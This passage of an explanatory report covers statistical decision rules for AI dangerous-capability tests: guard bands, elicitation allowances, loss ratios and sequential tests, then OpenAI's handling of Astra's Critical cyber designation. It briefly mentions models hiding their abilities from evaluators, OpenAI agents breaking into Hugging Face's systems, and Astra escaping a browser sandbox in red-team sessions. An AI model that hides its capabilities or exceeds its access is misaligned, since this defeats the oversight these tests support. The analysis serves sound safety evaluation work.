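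Some of these errors cancel when evaluators compare two models. Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28% too, so METR could be more confident that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly better than GPT-5 than it could be about either model's horizon. Comparing two models therefore requires a smaller allowance for the choice of tasks than comparing one model with a fixed capability limit.

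The March analysis mostly concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. METR had just corrected a mistake in the fitting, a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Other defensible choices also changed the result:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
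| Other reasonable success curves | Up to about 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Roughly 10–15% lower |
| Adjustment for errors in human completion times | Perhaps 25–40% lower |

The curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its performance improves. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the original curve had to be flat enough to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. When METR checked how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit, a version with the same steepness for every model did best.

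Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A guard band expressed as a fixed factor, such as half the limit, would therefore give much less protection in the 2-to-30-minute range than above it.

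METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and most of the alternatives stayed within its published interval. But that interval was very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, says it was wide because there were few very long tasks and the model had nearly mastered the task set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model can't complete to put an upper bound on its ability. The upper end of the interval matters most for a capability limit.

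Adding tasks helps narrow the uncertainty interval. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest.

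Models then became too capable for the larger task set as well. In May 2026, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing an AI evaluation. METR's researchers didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Open-ended tasks may be closer to real research, but human judges have to score them, which adds another source of error.

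### Random and systematic error

Random errors differ from one trial or task to the next, so they partly cancel when evaluators average the results. A systematic error pushes all the results in the same direction, so averaging more of them does not reduce it.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside re-analysis, illustrates the difference with METR's human completion times. METR's standard calculation treats each time as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in each time widens the intervals for the horizons by only 14%. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another.

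The same source of error can be random or systematic depending on what the evaluators repeat. Differences between servers cause random error if each trial runs on a different server, but systematic error if all the trials run on the same one.

OIML's guide to conformity decisions assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it knows about. The standard uncertainty includes any remaining uncertainty about those corrections. Evaluators can correct for a grader that misses successes, because people can regrade some of the attempts more accurately for comparison. They can't correct for incomplete elicitation this way, because no reference test reveals everything a model can do.

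### Weak elicitation favours a false pass

Elicitation error can only lower a score, because poor elicitation can hide a skill the model has but good elicitation can't bring out a skill it lacks. Sampling error can raise or lower the score.

Suppose a model could succeed 25% of the time with the best tools, which puts it over the 20% limit, but only 15% of the time with the evaluators' tools. Guarded acceptance, which passes a model with 13 or fewer successes, would pass this model in 35% of tests with the evaluators' tools, compared with 0.2% with the best tools.

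More trials make the under-elicited model more likely to pass. With 1,000 independent trials, the sampling error is smaller, so the same 5% false-pass risk allows an acceptance limit of about 17.9%. The extra trials do not correct the under-elicitation, so the model still succeeds about 15% of the time and now passes in more than 99% of tests.

One reasonable objection is that capability tests often err in the other direction, overstating what AI can do in real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR finds that AI agents do better on them than in messier work. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming tasks and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark projections with data from inside AI companies. It estimates that AI can complete real research tasks of about 9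 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Projections based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

This gap may make a false pass less harmful, but is a poor reason to ignore elicitation. The company data come from ordinary research work, where people give AI whatever tasks need doing. An attacker can choose tasks that AI does well and keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The two errors might roughly cancel for one kind of attack but not for another, and a guard band calculated from sampling error would be the same for both.

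### Better elicitation or an added allowance

Evaluators can respond by improving their elicitation until they have good reason to think little ability remains hidden. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other sets of agent software, including OpenAI's Codex, and both seemed to do worse than METR's. OpenAI said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR didn't verify this independently.

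These checks reduce the doubt about weak elicitation but can't remove it. If more compute or a different tool doesn't help, the evaluators may have missed a better way to use it.

How good the elicitation has to be depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do. Evaluators may have an advantage if they can test a version without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. This could be enough against amateurs, but perhaps not against a state with expert staff. If attackers steal the model's weights, they can fine-tune it too, and most of the advantage disappears. When the threat is an AI system acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and the system might use abilities that nobody found in testing.

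The policy can also add an allowance for whatever the evaluators might have missed. If $a$ is the allowance in percentage points, the acceptance limit becomes

$$A = T - w - a.$$

The guard band $w$ still covers random error. With 100 independent trials and a 5% false-pass risk, a 5-point allowance for weak elicitation lowers the acceptance limit from 13.4% to 8.4%. The allowance is always subtracted from the limit because weak elicitation can only lower the score.

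A multiplier may be more realistic than a fixed number of points. If experts think that better tools could double a model's success rate, the evaluators must be confident that the measured rate is below 10%. With 100 independent trials and a 5% false-pass risk, the model then passes only if it succeeds four times or fewer.

Neither version would have helped much with GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%. Covering a fourteenfold increase would require showing that the measured rate is below about 1.4%. A model exactly at that rate would score zero in 24% of tests with 100 trials, so even a score of zero wouldn't be enough to pass at the 5% significance level.

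Evaluators have to judge how large the allowance should be. They can look at how much earlier models' scores rose after people found better ways to use them, but a new model may have more or less hidden ability than those models did, so statistical methods can't provide a 95% guarantee that the allowance is large enough.

A decision rule should therefore state the allowance and the guard band separately. People can then argue about the allowance without revisiting the statistics, and the allowance won't shrink when the evaluators run more trials. With 1,000 independent trials, the guard band falls from 6.6 to about 2.1 points, but a 5-point allowance stays the same, so the acceptance limit is 12.9%. If the rule stated only a combined margin of 11.6 points, readers could easily miss that most of the margin left after the extra trials comes from expert judgement.

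## How wide should the guard band be, and how many trials does it demand?

The guard bands described so far have a false-pass risk of 5% or 2.3%, which are conventional figures in metrology. Neither figure depends on how much harm a dangerous AI model could do. A policy's writers can instead calculate the width of the band from how bad a false pass and a false fail would each be.

### From the costs of errors to a guard band

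The loss ratio, $L$, is the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. If a false fail costs 1 unit, a false pass costs $L$ units. Let $q$ be the probability, given the score, that the model is above the capability limit. Passing the model has an expected cost of $qL$, and failing it has an expected cost of $1-q$. Passing costs no more than failing when $qL \le 1-q$, which means

$$q \le \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

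With a loss ratio of 100, the model should pass only if there is less than about a 1% chance that it is above the limit.

Turning this into a score requires an assumption about what the evaluators knew before the test. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every true rate as equally plausible beforehand. The formula from OIML then gives the probability that the model is below the limit as $\Phi((T-y)/u)$, where $y$ is the score and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This probability must be at least $L/(1+L)$, so the guard band is

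$$w = u\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{L}{1+L}\right).$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the loss ratio $L$ is 1 and the band has no width, which is simple acceptance. A ratio above 1 gives a positive band, which is guarded acceptance, and a ratio below 1 gives guarded rejection. The table shows the results for the running example, where $u$ is 4 percentage points.

| Loss ratio | Highest tolerable chance that a pass is false | Guard band (points) | Acceptance limit |
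|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | −5.3 | 25.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5.3 | 14.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.3 | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12.4 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 14.9 | 5.1% |

The model that scored 17% has about a 23% chance of being over the limit. It should pass only if a false pass is at most 3.4 times as bad as a false fail.

The band widens slowly as the loss ratio rises. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 lowers the acceptance limit by only about 3 points, because a normal distribution has very little probability far from its centre. Two people whose estimates of the harm from a false pass differ tenfold may therefore agree about most models. But the calculation relies on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least accurate. Under an exact calculation with the binomial distribution and the same flat prior, a model passes with 10 or fewer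 successes at a loss ratio of 100, and with 8 or fewer at 1,000.

Both cutoffs would often fail a safe model. A model with a true rate of 10%, half the limit, would pass 58% of the time at the first cutoff and 32% at the second. If the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten related tasks, $u$ would be 5.5 points, as calculated earlier, and the acceptance limit for a loss ratio of 100 would fall to 7.2%.

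### What the evaluators knew before the test

Evaluators usually know something about a model before they test it, such as how its predecessor did. Kaur gives a version of the rule that uses this knowledge. Let $O_0$ be the odds that the model is dangerous before the test, meaning the probability that it is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. The likelihood ratio, $\Lambda$, compares how probable the test result would be for a dangerous model and for a safe one. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the test, and the model should pass if those odds are at most $1/L$. The likelihood ratio must therefore satisfy

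$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

In the made-up population from earlier, safe models succeed 10% of the time and dangerous ones 25%. At these rates, each success in place of a failure triples the likelihood ratio. For 17 successes in 100 trials, the ratio is about 1.6, meaning a dangerous model is about 1.6 times as likely as a safe one to produce that result.

If a tenth of the models are dangerous, $O_0$ is 1/9, and with a loss ratio of 100 a model may pass only if $\Lambda$ is at most 0.09, which allows up to 14 successes. The maximum is 12 if half of the models are dangerous and 10 if nine-tenths are. Raising the assumed share of dangerous models from a tenth to nine-tenths therefore lowers the cutoff by only four successes.

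The assumed success rates can matter just as much. If dangerous models succeed 21% of the time instead of 25%, they are harder to tell from safe ones, and with even prior odds the highest passing count drops from 12 to 9. A policy that uses Kaur's rule therefore has to state both success rates, the loss ratio and the prior odds.

### Can anyone name the loss ratio?

One objection is that nobody knows how much harm to expect from a false pass. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and the probability that one false pass would lead to it is a guess. The harm from a false fail is easier to estimate from lost revenue, but it also includes the benefits users lose by not having the model.

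A policy that doesn't state a loss ratio still acts on one, however. With a flat prior, the width of the band determines it:

$$L = \frac{\Phi(w/u)}{1-\Phi(w/u)}.$$

In the running example, the common band of two standard uncertainties implies a loss ratio of about 43. An acceptance limit of 10%, half the capability limit, implies about 160. A guarded rejection rule that fails models only at 28% or more implies that a false fail is 43 times as bad as a false pass. If a regulator declines to put a price on a catastrophe and compares scores directly with the capability limit, it is treating a catastrophe and a delayed release as equally bad, unless it already had strong reasons before the test to think the model was safe.

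That exception matters because readers can infer only the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds from an acceptance limit. A developer could believe that a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail and still defend simple acceptance if it thought the odds of danger before the test were 1 to 100, but it would then have to explain where those odds came from.

People also disagree about prior odds, and there is little data on advanced AI to settle the disagreement. Kaur acknowledges that base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms are contested and mostly unmeasured. Evaluators can partly avoid the dispute by publishing the likelihood ratio, which readers can combine with their own odds. Someone still has to choose the odds for the official decision, and Kaur asks evaluators to state them in the reporting template, together with the loss ratio.

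A more technical objection is that the rule treats every false pass as equally bad, whether the model's true rate is 21% or 90%. Suppose instead that the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the limit, and that each point above the limit counts 100 times as much as each point below it. Balancing the expected losses then gives a guard band of 6.9 points, compared with 9.3 under fixed losses, and raises the acceptance limit from 10.7% to 13.1%. The band is narrower because passing a model just above the limit now counts as only a small loss.

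The right version depends on how the policy's writers chose the capability limit. If the danger jumps at 20%, fixed losses are reasonable. If they set the limit low out of caution, a model slightly above it may not be very dangerous, and a large fixed loss ratio would count the same caution twice.

### Limits close to zero

For some capabilities, a 20% success rate would be far too high a limit, because an attacker who can try thousands of times may need only one success. The normal formula fails for very low limits. If a model has no successes in 100 trials, calculating $u$ from its score gives zero, wrongly implying that the result is certain. Calculating $u$ at a limit of 1% instead gives about 1 percentage point for the same 100 trials. The guard band for a 5% risk would then be 1.6 points, wider than the limit itself, so no model could pass.

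Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, note that medical researchers met this problem with complications that hadn't yet occurred in any patient. Their usual solution is the rule of three. A model with true success rate $p$ has no successes in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

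$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a success, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

Kaur applies this to tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for capabilities. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used public test, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. The bound says little about rarer harms, as Kaur's figures show:

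| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 requests | Requests needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests would almost always pass the 520-request test. At the scale of a popular chatbot, it could still produce many harmful answers each day.

Requiring zero successes can also fail safe models. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model passes only if it has no successes in 299 trials. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail about 26% of the time. Evaluators could instead run 628 trials and allow two successes, which keeps the false-pass risk at 5% and cuts that model's chance of failing to under 3%. They would need to choose between the two designs before the test.

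Kaur's evidence threshold requires many more trials. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a clean result must make the odds of danger 100 times lower. Kaur compares a model at a given harm rate with a model at half that rate and finds that this takes 915 trials at 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. These numbers are higher than those in the table because a clean result is unlikely for the safer model too. With 915 trials, a model at the acceptable rate of 0.5% would produce a clean result only about 1% of the time. A clean result would be strong evidence, but few acceptable models would get one, so a practical rule would need more trials and would have to allow some harmful answers.

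The same comparison shows when a clean result is informative. If the rate of concern is 1%, a model at that rate would typically give about five harmful answers in 520 trials. A single harmful answer therefore counts in the model's favour, making the odds of danger almost seven times lower. A clean result is 1.4 times as strong as that evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. At a rate of concern of 0.1%, a single harmful answer counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean result, by a factor of 1.7 on the same scale.

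Testing becomes impractical when the rate of concern is very low. Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent trials and asks only that a clean result halve the odds of danger. Even this requirement cannot be met if the rate of concern is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence.

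More trials also can't show how a model behaves on requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages and found the test requests more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Ordinary messages don't represent a determined attacker's well, so this doesn't prove the tests miss real attacks. But the 0.57% bound applies to requests drawn in the same way as the 520 in the test, and extending it to real use requires a separate argument.

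### Tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones

So many trials are needed because the rates being compared are both close to zero. A single trial then ends the same way for almost every model, so it gives little information. A test that dangerous models nearly always fail and safe models nearly always pass needs far fewer trials.

Kaur measures this difference and calls it discrimination. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the test procedure brings out the dangerous behaviour if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ the same probability if the model is safe. When the procedure finds nothing, the result carries

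$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds of danger.

Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to get a model to complete a dangerous task, and such a campaign succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine, which is about 3.2 bits of evidence. Three independent failed campaigns lower them by a factor of 729, more than the factor of 100 needed when the loss ratio is 100 and the prior odds are even. With a fixed set of requests used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 requests to get as much evidence as one failed campaign provides.

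However often the procedure succeeds with dangerous models, a failure is evidence of safety only if the procedure succeeds less often with safe ones. If it also succeeded with 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together would provide less evidence than one of the campaigns above. If it succeeded with 90% of both, a failure would provide no evidence, because it would be equally likely with either kind of model.

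These figures are illustrative, and the real ones would be hard to obtain. To estimate $q_1$, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model that they know has the capability. If they run ten campaigns against it and nine succeed, the estimate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. At 61%, each failed campaign would divide the odds of danger by only 2.3, so a hundredfold reduction would take six campaigns instead of three. Estimating $q_0$ is harder still, because it requires a model that evaluators already know is safe. The positive control also misleads evaluators if the model under test hides its ability in a way that the reference model does not.

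Evaluators must also count each campaign, rather than each prompt, as a trial. Under Kaur's definition, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert and no shared notes. Counting the 100 prompts as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Exact tests and weak negative results

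In their 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test assumes that the model is at or above the threshold unless evaluators find enough evidence to reject that assumption. They derive exact tests for small samples, along with curves that show how often a truly safe model would pass.

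*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which studies stopping language models' reasoning early to save computation, uses an exact test of the same kind. If a system makes $k$ errors in $n$ trials, the p-value is the probability that a system exactly at the limit would make $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ trials. For the model with 17 successes in 100 trials and a 20% limit, counting successes instead of errors gives a p-value of 27%, which is weak evidence that the model is below the limit.

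This method also shows when a test is too small for any result to support a pass. A model at the 20% limit has about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of no successes in ten trials, so even that result can't rule out the limit at the 5% level. Ruling it out takes at least 14 trials, and a model passes a 14-trial test only if it has no successes. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail that test about half the time.

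An evaluation like this is underpowered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that several widely cited negative findings are also underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. The models in those evaluations may well be safe, but the evaluations were too small to show it.

The same problem arises in studies of how much a model helps people, where trials are more expensive because each one requires a human participant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends giving such studies at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If 10% of novices succeed at a task without AI and the smallest worrying increase is to 20%, a study with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 270 people in each group. A smaller study could easily find no statistically significant difference even if the model were dangerous.

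The same paper therefore recommends equivalence tests for claims of safety. Researchers choose the largest acceptable effect in advance, then must show that the true effect lies within that bound. This is guarded acceptance applied to the difference between two groups. A study with too few participants can't pass, because its range of plausible effects is too wide to fit within the bound.

### Stopping a test early

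A sequential test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which is checked after every trial, while a fixed test of 100 trials continues even if the first 50 have made the answer clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They report that it reduces the average number of trials by up to 40% for models that lack the capability, without raising the risk of error.

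Suppose the evaluators want to distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 10%. They start with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each success doubles it, because success is twice as likely at 20% as at 10%, and each failure multiplies it by $0.8/0.9$, or about 0.89. To match the fixed test with a 13-success cutoff, they need a 5% false-pass risk at the limit and a 12% chance of failing a model at 10%. Wald's boundaries for these risks are

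$$\frac{0.05}{0.88} \approx 0.057 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.95}{0.12} \approx 7.9.$$

The model passes when the ratio falls to the lower boundary and fails when it rises to the upper one. It could pass after 25 trials without a success, or fail after three successes in a row. A model with a true success rate of 10% would need about 65 trials on average, compared with 100 for the fixed test.

No sequential test can do much better. *agent-risk* (2026), which studies how to assess changes to AI agents, proves a lower limit on the average number of trials. If a test passes models above the capability limit $T$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$, and passes a model with true rate $p$ with a probability of at least $1-\beta$, it needs on average at least

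$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\ \alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\ T)}$$

independent trials of that model. Here $\mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how easy it is to tell two success rates apart. For the test above, the minimum is about 62 trials. If evaluators wanted the same 88% chance of passing for a model with a true rate of 15%, they would need at least 270 on average, because 15% is much harder to distinguish from 20%.

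*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example with a larger saving, in which the sequential test needs about 58 sessions to tell a reliability of 95% from one of 85%, compared with 184 for a fixed test. That fixed test uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that makes few assumptions and therefore requires more data than necessary. An ordinary fixed test with a 5% risk of each type of error would need about 90 sessions, so the saving would be about a third, close to what Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found.

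The guarantee holds only if the team sets the boundaries before the test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that the guarantee fails if a team watches the results on a dashboard and stops when they look good. The paper replaces the sequential test with a certificate that stays valid no matter when the team stops.

Sequential testing has other difficulties in AI evaluations. Evaluators have to randomize the order of the tasks, because starting with the hardest ones would make almost any model look safe at first. Evaluators who run all the trials at once on many servers would save little time by stopping early, although they could run the trials in batches and check the results after each batch.

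### Several capabilities and several versions

Developers test a model for more than one dangerous capability, and every test adds a chance of error. Suppose a model is just above the limit for five capabilities and takes a separate 100-trial test for each, with a cutoff of 13 successes. Each test has a 4.7% chance of a false pass, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 21%.

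Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With five capabilities, each test may have a false-pass risk of only 1%, which lowers the cutoff from 13 successes to 10. The Simes correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. On its own, it shows only that at least one capability is below its limit, and evaluators need a further step to identify which.

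*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision-support systems before deployment, uses a third method, the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, for eight pass-or-fail criteria. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with an eighth of the permitted risk, the next smallest with a seventh, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. It controls the chance of any false claim as well as Bonferroni does and rejects at least as many hypotheses.

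*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* seems to recommend the opposite. It warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and asks researchers to report uncorrected results as well. The two positions differ because the tests start from opposite assumptions. In a typical study of human uplift, researchers assume that the model makes no difference and look for evidence that it does, so a stricter test makes danger harder to find. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is present, so a stricter test makes it harder for a model to pass.

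Whether a correction is necessary also depends on the decision. If a developer may release a model only when it passes all five tests, no correction is needed, because a model above any limit would still have to pass the test for that limit, and its chance of doing so is at most 4.7%. A correction is necessary if each pass has its own consequence, such as removing the safeguards for that capability.

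Requiring five passes makes safe models more likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 10% on every capability would pass all five tests only about half the time with a cutoff of 13, and 7% of the time with a cutoff of 10. With 300 trials for each capability, it would pass all five about 97% of the time, even with the Bonferroni correction.

The correction has a smaller effect when the limit is near zero. Colombi and colleagues give the corrected rule of three for $M$ categories as $\ln(M/\alpha)/n$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted risk. If evaluators look for 20 types of harm in the same 520 trials and find none, the upper bound for every type is about 1.2%, roughly twice the bound for a single type. $M$ has to include every type they looked for. Counting only the types that never appeared would break the guarantee, because the size of the correction would then depend on the results.

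A similar problem arises if a developer tests many versions of a model and releases one that passes. If it tests 20 versions that are all just above the limit, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one falsely passes is about 60%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* addresses this by limiting the chance that any unsafe candidate passes, so its users can choose the cheapest candidate that passes.

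### More trials or a wider band

For a given loss ratio, evaluators can accept a wide guard band or run more trials to narrow it. The risk of passing a model just above the limit is about the same either way, but more of the safe models fail with the wide band. The table uses a loss ratio of 100 and a flat prior.

| Independent trials | Guard band (points) | Passes with | True rate 10% | True rate 15% | True rate 17% |
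|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 | 10 or fewer successes | 58% | 10% | 4% |
| 400 | 4.7 | 61 or fewer | over 99% | 59% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 170 or fewer | over 99% | 96% | 52% |

Halving the band takes four times as many trials, because $u$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. The benefit depends on the model's true rate. At a true rate of 15%, going from 100 to 400 trials raises the chance of passing by 49 percentage points, so the 300 extra trials are worth running if a false fail costs more than about 600 trials would. A developer with a valuable model to release would probably run them for automated tasks that a computer can score, but might not if each trial required a human participant and a laboratory.

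No reasonable number of trials is enough for models close to the limit. To have an 80% chance of passing at a loss ratio of 100, a model with a true rate of 10% needs about 140 trials, one at 15% needs about 610, and one at 19% needs about 16,000. Raising the loss ratio to 1,000 increases the first two numbers by a little more than half. The number of trials therefore depends much more on how close the model is to the limit than on how bad a false pass would be.

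These figures assume independent trials, but evaluators often run out of new tasks before they run out of money, and further attempts at the same tasks add much less information. Once the band is smaller than the allowance for weak elicitation, evaluators would do better to spend money on improving elicitation than on narrowing the band further.

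## Which decision rules do developers, evaluators and regulators use now?

OpenAI's policy and the European Union's Code of Practice both call for safety margins, but neither specifies how wide they should be. OpenAI leaves the decision to experts, who weigh test scores alongside other evidence. METR came closer to a calculated guard band in an evaluation that compared a worst-case forecast with a bound of 20 hours.

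### OpenAI's written rule and its practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability limits, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines these limits in words rather than as success rates. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Under the framework, a High model needs safeguards before release, and OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

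OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a limit. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the limit, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming. These options resemble the three verdicts that some laboratories use, but no fixed range of scores leads to a deep dive. The group weighs all the evidence together, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation.

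As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on expert judgement rather than a binding numerical rule. It doesn't list the indicative thresholds, and according to a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations either. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often the process would pass a dangerous model.

In practice, OpenAI has sometimes been stricter. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, explains that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. OpenAI also regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower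 bound on what a model can do.

This is guarded acceptance, because doubtful cases fail. A model with 17 successes in 100 trials would fail against a 20% limit, since the result doesn't rule out a true rate above 20%. But no test can rule that out with certainty, so someone has to decide how small the remaining chance must be. OpenAI's phrase "unable to rule out" fits either a 5% chance, which gives an acceptance limit of 13.4% in the running example, or a 0.1% chance, which gives 7.6%.

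The precaution is also less burdensome at some thresholds than at others. Once a company has built the safeguards for a High model, applying them to the next model is fairly cheap, even if that model does not need them. A false fail then causes only a small loss, which raises the loss ratio and justifies a wide guard band. In *OpenAI*, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. A false fail at the Critical level causes a much larger loss if it halts development.

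### Astra's path to the Critical level

The first test of the Critical threshold came in August 2026, when OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, August 7, 2026). A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

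OpenAI tightened security before it had firmly established whether Astra warranted a Critical designation. It introduced isolated test environments and stricter limits on network access, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The evaluations were a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It announced the Critical designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

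The evidence for that designation came from benchmarks and expert-led sessions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found two other, unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In the expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

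OpenAI gave no score at which a model becomes Critical, but it hardly needed one to fail a model. A model that has built a working attack can clearly build one, so sampling error matters little. Whether the systems Astra broke into amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is still a matter of judgement. Clearing a model would be much harder with a test of this size. If the limit were a 20% success rate and the 20 tasks were independent, a model could pass at the 5% level only with no successes, because a model exactly at the limit would succeed on one task or none in about 7% of tests.

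OpenAI's response to the fail was also a judgement. The 2025 framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, after a separate security incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and continued smaller work under stricter controls. By September 1, it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. This is arguably consistent with the framework, since OpenAI used the delay to build the missing safeguards. But the framework had also promised an update before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way on August 18, so OpenAI had not settled the consequences of a fail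 when its first model failed.

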